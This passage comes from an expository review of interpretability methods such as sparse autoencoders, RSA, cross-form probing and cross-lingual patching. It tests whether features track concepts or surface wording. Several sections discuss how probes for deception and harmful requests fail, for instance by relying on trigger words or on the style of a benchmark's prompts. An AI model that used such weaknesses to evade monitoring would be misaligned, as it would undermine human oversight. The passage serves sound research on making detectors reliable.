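For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25, and the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 however many other directions there are. If the varied part has 16 directions, its coordinates have a typical size of 1/√16 = 0.25, and on average about five of them exceed the cutoff. With 100 directions, the typical size is only 0.1 and about one coordinate exceeds the cutoff, so the autoencoder loses almost all of the varied part even though its overall strength is unchanged.

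The theorem limits how much of the varied part the autoencoder can recover on average, measured by squared length:

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

recovered share ≤ √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

The quantity u is the cutoff divided by the typical size of a coordinate. With λ/b = 0.5, increasing the number of directions from 16 to 100 raises u from 1 to 2.5 and lowers the limit from about 48% to about 1.4%. These limits are loose; an exact formula in the paper's proof gives 15% and 0.24%.

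Many newer autoencoders have no such penalty and simply keep the K largest coordinates. A second theorem covers these:

recovered share ≤ K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

An autoencoder that keeps 20 coordinates could recover at most about 10% of a part that spreads over 4,000 directions.

The result depends on assuming that the cue has a stable direction and the rest of the reasoning does not. Mathematically, v₁ doesn't have to be a word. If a network represented a change of plan along the same direction however the change was worded, that direction could take the place of v₁, and sparsity would favour it for the same reason. The theorem explains why an autoencoder would miss reasoning that is widely spread, but it can't show that a real model's reasoning is spread this way.

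Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments, not to fully explain how autoencoders learn. They also distinguish the effect from feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a broader one.

### Concepts spread over several features

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest, because Ma and colleagues limit it to individual features that researchers select by contrasting two kinds of text. They do not rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. The model might also represent reasoning across many features, or in a nonlinear way that no single feature captures.

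Suppose five features each respond to a different fifth of the ways to express a change of plan. A researcher who tests them one at a time would reject all five, because each misses 80% of paraphrases and fails the test of semantic invariance. Yet their sum responds to every wording. Token insertion and the search for counterexamples need only a score for each text, so researchers can run both on the sum.

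Another option is to train the autoencoder on longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* does this by averaging activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. The paper selects one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, then tests it on new texts that contain either the reasoning without its usual cue words or the cue words without the reasoning. When a passage described a change of plan without words like "wait", the best passage-level feature detected it 66% of the time, compared with less than 5% for features from two ordinary autoencoders.

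The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The researchers removed the words that strongly activated the ordinary features, but kept them in the texts without reasoning. They did not do this for the words that strongly activated the passage-level features.

The combined scores are also lower than the 66%. They average two rates over all five kinds of reasoning: how often a feature detects reasoning without the cue words, and how often it stays inactive when the cue words appear without reasoning. The two ordinary autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of one passage-level design scored 59.2% to 64.0%. A feature that is never active would score 50%, because it would fail every test of the first kind and pass every test of the second. The passage-level features beat that baseline, but not by enough to be reliable detectors of reasoning.

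### Token concentration and entropy

Testing one feature by token insertion takes hundreds of new texts. A quicker check, the token concentration ratio, uses only activations that researchers have already collected. It is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. If a feature's activations add up to 1,000 and 700 of that falls on those tokens, the ratio is 0.7.

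Heap and colleagues used activation entropy to compare trained and random models. Dividing this entropy by its maximum gives a normalised entropy, which is near 0 if one token dominates and 1 if the activation is spread evenly across tokens. For example, if four tokens account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a feature's activation, the entropy is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, so the normalised entropy is 0.68.

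In Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues found lower concentration and higher entropy in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This was one reason they looked for reasoning features in middle to late layers. Across the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average concentration ranged from 0.40 to 0.71.

However, low concentration did not mean that features were less sensitive to inserted tokens. Average concentration was lowest (0.40) at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B with mathematics problems, where 90% of the candidates responded to insertion. It was highest at layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B with general questions, where only 64% responded.

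The two measures can disagree in either direction. A feature that is active on "I" only when the writer is announcing a plan would have high concentration, but inserting "I" into a recipe would barely activate it. A feature that responds to any of 500 technical terms would have low concentration, but inserting any three of them would activate it. The ratio is useful for choosing which features to examine first, but it can't replace changing the text.

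In the extreme case, a feature responds to a single token. Even then, the results can depend on the autoencoder. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared different families of autoencoders on the same language model. Removing such a feature eliminated the target token with one family, but with another, a replacement took over almost immediately.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

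The opposite test keeps the same word but changes its meaning. "To escape punishment, the pupil chose to lie" and "After its walk, the dog chose to lie in the sun" use "lie" in unrelated senses. A feature for dishonesty should be active on the first "lie" and inactive on the second.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a set of tests from words with several meanings. They found that autoencoders with a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity are not necessarily better at separating the meanings, and that deeper layers and attention help to separate them. This makes sense, because only attention can bring in information from the surrounding words, such as those that mention the punishment or the dog.

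Changing a single number can also change a sentence's meaning. For example, raising the dose in a sentence about a painkiller can make it describe an emergency instead of an ordinary evening, with every other word the same. Research on emotion features uses this kind of template.

Probes that detect harmful requests have done badly on such tests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that these probes mostly learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. On Gemma 3 4B, their accuracy was 98.6 to 100% on the original prompts, but only 8 to 37% on versions cleaned to control for these patterns.

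*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is safe because it is about stopping a computer program. The probes had a higher AUROC than a text-only classifier, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 in each of four model families. They must have used information that the classifier could not easily extract from the words.

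That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that other authors wrote in a different way. At their default threshold, the probes flagged roughly a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes may have learned the style of the XSTest prompts along with their content.

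### The same meaning in different forms

Researchers can also change the wording of a text but keep its meaning, then check whether the same features respond. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Gemma 2 9B (about 70 times as many). It uses 688 short texts in 241 matched sets. One set is "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Other sets vary the formality of a sentence or express the same instruction in Python and in plain English.

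For each combination of topic and form, the author looked for specialist features, which are active on many texts of that kind and few texts about other topics. The comparison left out other forms of the same topic, so a feature for subtraction in general could be a specialist for both "8-3" and "Eight minus three". This kept the method from favouring narrow features.

The author then measured how much the lists of specialists overlapped, using Jaccard similarity:

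Jaccard similarity = features on both lists / features on at least one list

If two lists of five share one feature, their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11, and if they share two, it is 2/8, or 0.25. The average similarity between forms of the same topic was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B. In about a third of the comparisons, the forms shared no specialists. The most selective features thus followed notation and wording more than meaning in both models, despite the difference in size.

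The full sets of feature activations, however, were more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics. The average cosine similarities were 0.50 and 0.14 in GPT-2 Small, and 0.83 and 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B. The author concludes that the whole representation groups texts by meaning even though the specialists detect form. This fits the idea that a concept can be spread over many features, none of which represents it alone.

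But some of the grouping could come from shared words. "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan" count as two forms of one meaning, although they differ only in the subject. The topics are also broad, such as mathematics or Python, and each has its own vocabulary. *Beyond Language*, which compared specific concepts, found that similarity between activations followed form far more than meaning. The post's author reports moderate confidence in the method. A stricter version would compare texts that have the same meaning but no shared words against texts that share many words but have different meanings.

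## Scoring stability across surface forms

To score how stable a representation is, researchers need a definition of invariance that covers any kind of rewording. Let f(x) be the network's activation on a text x, and let T be any change to the text that preserves the concept, such as a paraphrase or a switch from prose to code. The representation is invariant if

f(T(x)) ≈ f(x) for every such T

Opiełka and colleagues define stability as exact equality of f across surface forms. A whole activation is unlikely to meet that standard, because a model that is writing Python has to encode the fact that the text is Python. In practice, f is often only part of the activation, such as its component along a concept direction.

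Which changes count as T depends on the concept. Rewording a lie preserves both its falsehood and the intent to deceive. Turning the lie into an honest mistake preserves only the falsehood, so a representation of deceptive intent should change while a representation of falsehood should stay the same.

A network that has the same activation for every text also satisfies the definition, since it is perfectly invariant, but it is useless as a detector. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, rule this out with a second condition, selectivity, which allows two inputs to share a representation only if one is a transformed version of the other. This is stricter than a detector needs. A feature for dogs has to respond differently to texts with and without dogs, but it can be equally inactive on a recipe and a tax form.

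Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, combined the two requirements in a score for single units of vision networks:

score = local firing rate / global firing rate

A unit's local rate is the share of transformed versions of the images that activate it most strongly to which it still responds. Its global rate is the share of random images to which it responds, and its threshold is set to keep this at about 1%. The score is the local rate divided by the global rate. A unit that responds to 30% of the transformed images therefore scores 30, while a unit that is always active would score 1, because both its rates would be 100%. The score also works for text. A supposed deception feature that is active on 80% of reworded lies and 80% of honest texts would also score 1.

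### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare patterns of brain activity. It measures how well a hypothesis predicts which texts have similar activations. For a crossed set, the procedure is:

1. Record the activation for each text at one layer.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of activations, for example their cosine.
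3. Build a concept matrix, with a 1 for each pair of texts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair. Build a form matrix in the same way.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the measured similarities and each matrix, counting every pair once.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations because a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs are more similar, but not by how much.

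Suppose a set has four texts, which express addition and subtraction in prose and in code. They form six pairs:

| Pair | Similarity | Rank | Concept matrix | Form matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in prose, addition in code | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtraction in prose, subtraction in code | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition in prose, subtraction in prose | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition in code, subtraction in code | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
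| Addition in prose, subtraction in code | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition in code, subtraction in prose | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two pairs that share a concept have an average rank of 3.5. So do the other four, because two of them rank higher and two rank lower. The concept RSA is therefore exactly 0. The form RSA is about 0.87, short of 1 only because the form matrix predicts that the four pairs with different forms are equally similar, which they aren't.

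Yet texts that share a concept are twice as similar as texts that share nothing. The concept clearly affects the activations, but form affects them more, so pairs that share a form rank above pairs that share a concept. A low concept RSA therefore does not show that the concept is absent. One remedy is to leave out all pairs in the same form. That leaves two pairs that share a concept, at 0.6, and two that share nothing, at 0.3, and the concept RSA rises from 0 to 1.

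The size of a score also depends on how many pairs the matrix marks with a 1. If few of the measured similarities are tied,

RSA ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) · (2 · AUROC − 1)

Here p is the share of pairs marked 1, and AUROC is the chance that a random pair marked 1 is more similar than a random pair marked 0. The square root is the highest possible score, which is 0.75 if the matrix marks a quarter of the pairs and 0.38 if it marks 5%. A concept RSA and a form RSA are therefore rarely on the same scale.

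Ordinary significance tests fail here because the pairs are not independent. A set of 324 texts has 52,326 pairs, but each text belongs to 323 of them, so one unusually long text can lower 323 similarities. If a test treated the pairs as independent, a correlation of 0.01 would have a p-value of about 0.02.

A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of the texts, rebuilding the matrix and computing the correlation again. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is calculated from the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, using the same formula as for randomised networks. For concept RSA, labels are best shuffled only within each form, so that the set stays crossed.

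The test also shows when a set is too small. Four texts can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles reproduce the form matrix in the example. The matrix's score of 0.87, though high, therefore has a p-value of 1/3. The toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 stimuli for this test. Nili and colleagues also warn against using the test to decide which of two hypotheses fits better, because shuffling simulates the case where neither fits at all. For that comparison, they resample the stimuli or test the difference across subjects.

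RSA can also compare two sets of measured similarities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, had Llama 3 70B name everyday objects from descriptions, after varying numbers of examples. They then checked whether the similarities between objects depended on the examples. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples.

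Matching similarities between texts across surface forms is a weaker kind of invariance than f(T(x)) ≈ f(x). If switching from prose to code rotated every activation by 90 degrees, the similarities among the code texts would exactly match those among the prose texts, but a detector that had learned a direction from prose would not work on code.

### Cross-form probing

A more direct test is to train a probe on one form and apply it to another. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) explain the logic in *Multivariate cross-classification* with an experiment in which people see or touch an apple or a banana. Researchers train a classifier to identify the fruit from brain activity recorded while people look at it, then test the classifier on activity recorded while people touch the fruit. If the classifier succeeds, part of the activity pattern must be common to sight and touch.

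Two classifiers that each identify a fruit within one sense would not show that a brain region represents it the same way across senses, because the region could contain some cells for seen fruit and others for touched fruit. Kaplan and colleagues describe a region where classifiers could identify rock, paper, scissors gestures both when people made them and when they watched them, but a classifier trained in one condition failed in the other.

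With a language model, a researcher might train a probe to recognise concepts in prose and test it on code, then repeat this for every pair of forms. Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting results in both directions, because a probe may transfer from imagined actions to performed ones, for example, but not the reverse. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is similar, but it tests the probe on combinations of conditions held out of training.

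Accuracy can understate how well a direction transfers. Suppose a probe for deceptive intent gives honest letters a score of 0 and deceptive letters a score of 2, with a threshold of 1. Honest diary entries score 3 and deceptive ones score 5. The probe flags every diary entry, so its accuracy is 50% if half the entries are deceptive. Its AUROC is still 1, because every deceptive entry scores higher than every honest one. Reporting both metrics helps show whether a probe fails because the scores have shifted or because the direction no longer separates honest from deceptive text.

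Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran a large test of this kind, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, including several kinds of honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side in ten genres, such as diaries, letters and news reports. The direction was the difference between the two sides' average activations. When the researchers built the directions from nine genres and tested them on the tenth, the median AUROC was 0.999 to 1.000 across three models.

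These high scores don't establish what the directions track. The stories about deception may mention lies and secrets in all ten genres, so a detector of those words would transfer across genres just as well, unless the researchers also varied those words independently of deception.

Scherbakov and colleagues also passed the same stories through a model in five prompt formats, such as a user's message or the assistant's reply. Directions from different formats had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is a mild test, since the words of the story did not change.

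Their results show how much sampling noise can affect such comparisons. Two directions for the same concept, each computed from a separate set of 8 stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. A researcher who compared a direction from 8 letters per side with one from 8 diaries per side and found a cosine of 0.4 might conclude that the direction depends on genre, even though directions from two separate sets of letters would have agreed no better.

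### Entropy over forms

The third score applies to single neurons and needs no concept labels. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced it for languages, based on how often a neuron is active in each one. *Beyond Language* adapts it to forms by measuring how strongly a neuron responds. Its "neurons" are single numbers in the residual stream, not hidden units of a multilayer perceptron. For each one, it computes

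H = −Σ p_f · log p_f

where p_f is the neuron's average absolute activation on form f, divided by the sum of these averages over all forms. This works like the entropy over tokens, with forms in place of tokens: H is 0 if the neuron responds to one form only and highest if it responds equally to all of them.

A neuron can have high entropy without representing any concept. One that always has the same value gets the maximum score. So does a neuron that is +3 on every prose text and −3 on every piece of code, because the formula uses absolute values, even though this neuron perfectly distinguishes the two forms. A neuron that is almost never active may also look evenly spread. *Language-Specific Neurons* avoids a related mistake by requiring a minimum activation rate, without which a neuron could count as specific to a language that barely activates it.

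### Eighteen concepts in six forms

*Beyond Language* applies all three scores to TriForm, a benchmark of 18 reasoning concepts that range from modular arithmetic to mental rotation. Each concept has three instances with different numbers or entities. A program writes every instance in six forms (English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps), for a total of 324 texts. The researchers recorded the activation on the last token of each text at every layer of five models.

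The table gives their peak scores. The AUROCs for pairs are conversions with the formula above.

| Model | Concept RSA | As AUROC | Form RSA | As AUROC | Cross-form probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B parameters) | 0.100 | 0.63 | 0.430 | 0.84 | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.126 | 0.66 | 0.501 | 0.89 | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.485 | 0.88 | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.200 | 0.76 | 0.529 | 0.91 | 60.3% |
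| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.71 | 0.525 | 0.91 | 53.9% |

Form matters more than concept in every model, but the raw RSA scores exaggerate the difference. Only 5.3% of the pairs share a concept, while 16.4% share a form, so concept RSA cannot exceed 0.39 and form RSA cannot exceed 0.64. All concept scores were significant in permutation tests, and cross-form probing accuracy was far above the 5.6% expected from guessing.

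The entropy scores are less informative. *Beyond Language* counts a neuron as format-agnostic if its entropy is above the 90th percentile, so about 10% of neurons pass in any model. The share of these neurons peaked at 20 to 23% in the middle layers, which shows where the most evenly active neurons are but not how many neurons are independent of form.

The probing result may partly reflect shared details. All six versions of an instance come from one specification, so a probe trained on English could detect the numbers 47 and 7 in the Python version instead of modular arithmetic. Leaving out one instance of each concept, as well as one form, during training would prevent this. Some texts also name the concept. For example, the Python version of modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q", defines a function named `modus_ponens`.

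*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result for Qwen3-32B, which was given the same logic-circuit problems in 15 notations. In the last layer, differences in content accounted for 3.2% of the variance in activations, and notation accounted for the other 96.8%. The paper concludes that a model with a concept of a logic circuit that didn't depend on notation would place equivalent problems close together.

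That conclusion depends on requiring the whole activation to be invariant, but a probe could still recover the content from a small share of the variance. The last layer is also a poor place to look, because its activations directly affect the choice of the next token, which has to fit the notation.

### A shared subspace and the problem of circularity

If the concept signal occupies only a few directions, it should be possible to isolate them. *Beyond Language* averages the 18 activations for each concept, which largely cancels out the differences between forms. It then runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the 18 averages to find the ten directions along which they vary most.

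In what the researchers call a format-agnostic reasoning subspace, concept RSA rose to 0.32–0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39, and form RSA fell to 0.01–0.12. Cross-form probing improved to 53–72%.

The method risks circularity because it uses the concept labels to choose the directions and then checks whether texts with the same label are close together. Even random labels could pass this check. For example, 18 arbitrary groups of 18 texts would look well separated even if each text's activations were 4,096 independent random numbers, each with a variance of 1. Each text makes up 1/18 of its own group's average, so its dot product with that average would be about 4,096/18 ≈ 228, while its dot product with any other group's average would typically be about 15 above or below zero. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller but not zero.

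Testing on held-out concepts addresses this. The researchers built the subspace without 3, 6 or 9 of the concepts and then measured RSA on the missing ones. For the three models with detailed figures, held-out concept RSA was between 0.28 and 0.42, which the paper compares favourably with the 0.10 to 0.20 of the full activations. But a set with fewer concepts has a larger share of matching pairs, which raises the maximum score to between 0.53 and 0.81. Converting to AUROC makes the comparison fairer:

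| Model | Full activation, all concepts | Subspace, same concepts | Subspace, held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The subspace seems to help with new concepts, clearly in GPT-2 XL but only slightly in Mistral 7B. But much of its near-perfect separation of the original concepts came from fitting them. A subspace built for known kinds of deception might likewise do much worse on a new kind.

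The held-out probing scores need a similar correction. The paper compares accuracies of 29 to 45% with a chance level of 5.6%, which is correct if the probe chooses among all 18 concepts. If it chooses only among the held-out concepts, chance would be 33% with three held out, 17% with six and 11% with nine. GPT-2 XL's 38.2% with three held out would then be barely above chance, though its 29.1% with nine held out would still be well above it.

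The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, to test whether the model uses what the forms share. They replaced the last-token activation of a text with that of the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Patching an English activation into mathematical notation preserved 65 to 73% of them, averaged across layers, while patching one into Python preserved only 16 to 22%.

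The paper attributes this gap to the difference between declarative forms, which describe reasoning, and procedural ones, which spell out operations. It warns that safety measures developed on prose may be less effective on code. The warning is plausible, but patching between English and Chinese prose preserved only 27 to 50%, even though both are declarative. The overlap probably depends partly on which tokens tend to follow a text in each form. Patching in a different concept from English text would show how much of the overlap depends on the concept.

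Replacing only the ten shared directions preserved 90 to 96% of the top tokens, compared with 44 to 56% for the whole activation and 60 to 74% for the ten directions of greatest overall variance. (In all five models, the figure for the shared directions lies above its own 95% confidence interval, so the interval probably covers a different set of layers.) The high figure for the shared directions does not by itself show that the forms are compatible, because replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%, and a high figure can simply mean that the replaced directions have little effect on the top tokens.

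Removing the shared subspace changed the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, where 0 means no change. Removing just five directions that distinguish the forms changed them by 0.70 to 2.02. The models seem to use the shared directions, but their next-token predictions depended more on form.

### Concept vectors from attention heads

A whole activation mixes everything the model encodes at one layer, so Opiełka et al. (2025) instead applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to each attention head of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each prompt gave example pairs for a relation, such as opposites, and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. Antonyms and categories each appeared as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions.

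They summed the outputs of the three heads with the highest concept RSA and called the result a concept vector. For antonyms and categories, these vectors were fairly stable, with average similarities of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 across question formats. The vectors became more stable with more examples in the prompt, especially from one example to two. They often encoded the correct relation even when the model answered incorrectly. In a 2026 follow-up, Opiełka and colleagues still found traces of the question format in such vectors.

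The best head reached a concept RSA of 0.75 for these verbal relations, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "previous" and "next", the two concepts without a stable vector. With equal numbers of prompts per concept, the scores convert to AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.59. Picking the best of many heads inflates both scores, so it cannot explain the gap.

A better explanation may be that the forms of "next" were less alike. In one, the model continued a familiar list, as from Monday to Tuesday. In the others, it had to find the letter or word that came after an asterisk in a jumbled row. Order in a memorised list and position in a row are arguably different concepts. If so, T did not preserve the concept, and f need not stay the same.

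Opiełka and colleagues link the missing vectors to poor generalisation. Llama 3.1 70B answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the jumbled ones correctly, so it could often answer correctly without a shared linear encoding. But on puzzles about the next letter in a made-up alphabet, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal order to 0% with the two most heavily shuffled orders. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% is seven correct answers. The drop fits their explanation, though shuffling the alphabet also makes the puzzles harder for other reasons.

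The similarity scores were also hard to interpret on their own, because a difference of only 0.1 apparently separated vectors that worked from vectors that didn't. The researchers gave the models prompts that mixed antonyms with translations, then added an antonym vector to push them towards opposites. Vectors from French prompts, with a similarity of 0.8, worked as well as vectors from English ones, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts, with a similarity of 0.7, had almost no effect.

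### Searching for directions that are stable and selective

The methods so far start with a direction, head or neuron and score it. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, search for the directions that score best. They start with a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. Half of the latter stay close to the topic, for example by asking about France's currency. For any direction v, they compute

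λ(v) = average squared shift along v when the meaning changes / average squared shift along v when only the wording changes

If a change of meaning typically moves the activation by 3 along some direction and a paraphrase moves it by 0.5, the ratio of the squared changes is 9/0.25 = 36. The method adds a small constant to the denominator so that a direction along which the activation never changes scores 0, which excludes this trivial solution.

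Such a ratio is easy to overfit. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so for any ten paraphrases there are many directions along which their activations don't vary, and some of these have enormous ratios by chance. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore used half of the variants to find the directions and the other half to test them.

The test replaced the component of an activation along the best directions with the same component from another text. Across nine models, the next-token predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.03 to 0.05 if the other text was a paraphrase. They changed by 0.34 to 0.43 if it had a different meaning but came from the same set, and by 0.97 to 0.99 if it came from another of the 1,400 sets. Replacing the rest of the activation instead also changed the predictions, about as much for paraphrases as for changes of meaning, so the rest did not reflect wording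 alone.

Each set of directions belongs to one starting sentence, so the method is better suited to studying small changes in meaning around that sentence than to building a detector. The search may also find directions that track words instead of meanings. One paraphrase, about which language "holds official status in France", keeps the words "language", "official" and "France", while the question about currency drops "language" and "official". A direction that tracked the word "language" would therefore score well on the ratio, because it would be stable under that paraphrase and shift with the change of meaning.

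## Testing for sharing across languages and modalities

A translation, unlike a paraphrase, keeps almost none of the original words. "The dog ate my homework" and "Le chien a mangé mes devoirs" have no word in common, so a feature that responds to both can't depend on the spelling of "dog" or "homework". A picture of the event contains no words.

However, a translation keeps the topic, the sentiment and the order of ideas. The French sentence is still about school and a pet, and it still sounds like an excuse. Names, numerals and punctuation often stay the same too.

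Translation can rule out spelling as the explanation for a signal, but not vocabulary, because telltale words also have translations. A network may well have a single feature for "lie", "mentir" and "撒谎". A detector built on that feature would transfer perfectly to French and Chinese, but it would still flag an honest pupil who says "je ne mens pas" ("I'm not lying"). Researchers therefore still need a crossed set in every language they test.

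### Counting shared features

The simplest test compares the SAE features that are active on a text with those active on its translation. Suppose 200 features are active on an English paragraph, 200 on its French translation, and 80 on both. Together, the two texts activate 320 different features, so the Jaccard similarity of the two sets is 80/320 = 0.25.

That number means little without a baseline, because some features, such as those for commas, are active on almost any paragraph. The usual baseline is the overlap between an English paragraph and an unrelated French one. If these share 40 features, their overlap is 40/360 = 0.11, and the translated pair overlaps far more than unrelated text does. If they share 78, the overlap is 78/322 = 0.24, and the translated pair overlaps barely more than unrelated text does.

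The overlap between two English paraphrases is also useful as a ceiling, since even paraphrases don't activate exactly the same features. If unrelated paragraphs overlap at 0.11 and paraphrases at 0.43, the translation's overlap of 0.25 is about 44% of the way from the first to the second.

A score above the unrelated baseline may show only that the features share a topic. For deception, a better comparison is a French text about the same pupil, dog and homework in which the dog really did eat the homework.

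In 2025, Anthropic measured this overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. The baseline was unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Some of this difference could come from the feature dictionaries, which are separate for each model.

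Measuring the overlap of all active features mixes the concept with everything else in the paragraph. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead counts only the features that matter for one grammatical concept at a time, such as number, gender or tense. The study used the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and of Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each concept and language, the researchers trained a probe and found the 32 SAE features that influenced it most. The lists for two languages shared up to about 21 features, or 50% of the distinct features in both lists. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

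For comparison, the multilingual features for two different grammatical properties overlapped by 13.9% on average. Those for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%, probably because a single word often marks both, as "il" does in French. Two distinct concepts can therefore overlap by 40% if they usually occur together, and the same could happen with deception and falsehood.

Brinkmann and colleagues also switched off features to see whether the probes depended on them. In Llama 3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features accounted for most of the drop.

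The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct activations from other languages, but they may still lack features for whatever is peculiar to Turkish or Finnish, which would make the languages look more alike than they are.

### Patching a concept from one language into another

Overlap does not show that a model can take a concept from one language and use it in another. Activation patching tests this directly. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts. In their example, one prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation on the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time. The model's answer to the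 second prompt depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

The model apparently determines the output language before the concept. To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the word to be translated, rather than at the end of the prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model output the Chinese word for "book".

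These results fit two explanations. The model may represent "book" in the same way in every language and store the language separately. Or it may represent "German book" as one unit and have a separate way to translate it into each language. Averaging can distinguish them. If an activation is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*, the average over five languages is

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

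If a model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in, averaging the representations from five languages preserves the concept and blends the language parts together. If concept and language are a single unit, the model should have difficulty using the average.

Patching in the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than patching in an activation from a single language pair. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the benefit came from combining languages. The result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B. The models could also define the concept about as well from the averaged activation as from the word itself.

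The concepts were simple, and most have a direct equivalent in all the languages. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Deceptive intent differs even more from the tested concepts, because it usually belongs to a whole situation and no single word in the text expresses it.

Anthropic's researchers found that they could also transfer a relation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. But it switched to synonyms only when the researchers activated the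 synonym features at about four times their natural strength, so the experiment is clearer evidence of what these features can do than of what they normally do.

### When a model learns the same fact twice

A model may not share what it learns across languages. It could learn from a Spanish text that Alice Brown was born in Berlin and still be unable to say so in English. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied when this happens by training very small models, with about 2 million parameters, on facts about invented people written in two invented languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates, such as "… was born in …", and some facts appeared in both languages.

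The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. To explain the difference, the researchers defined a language unification score:

unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

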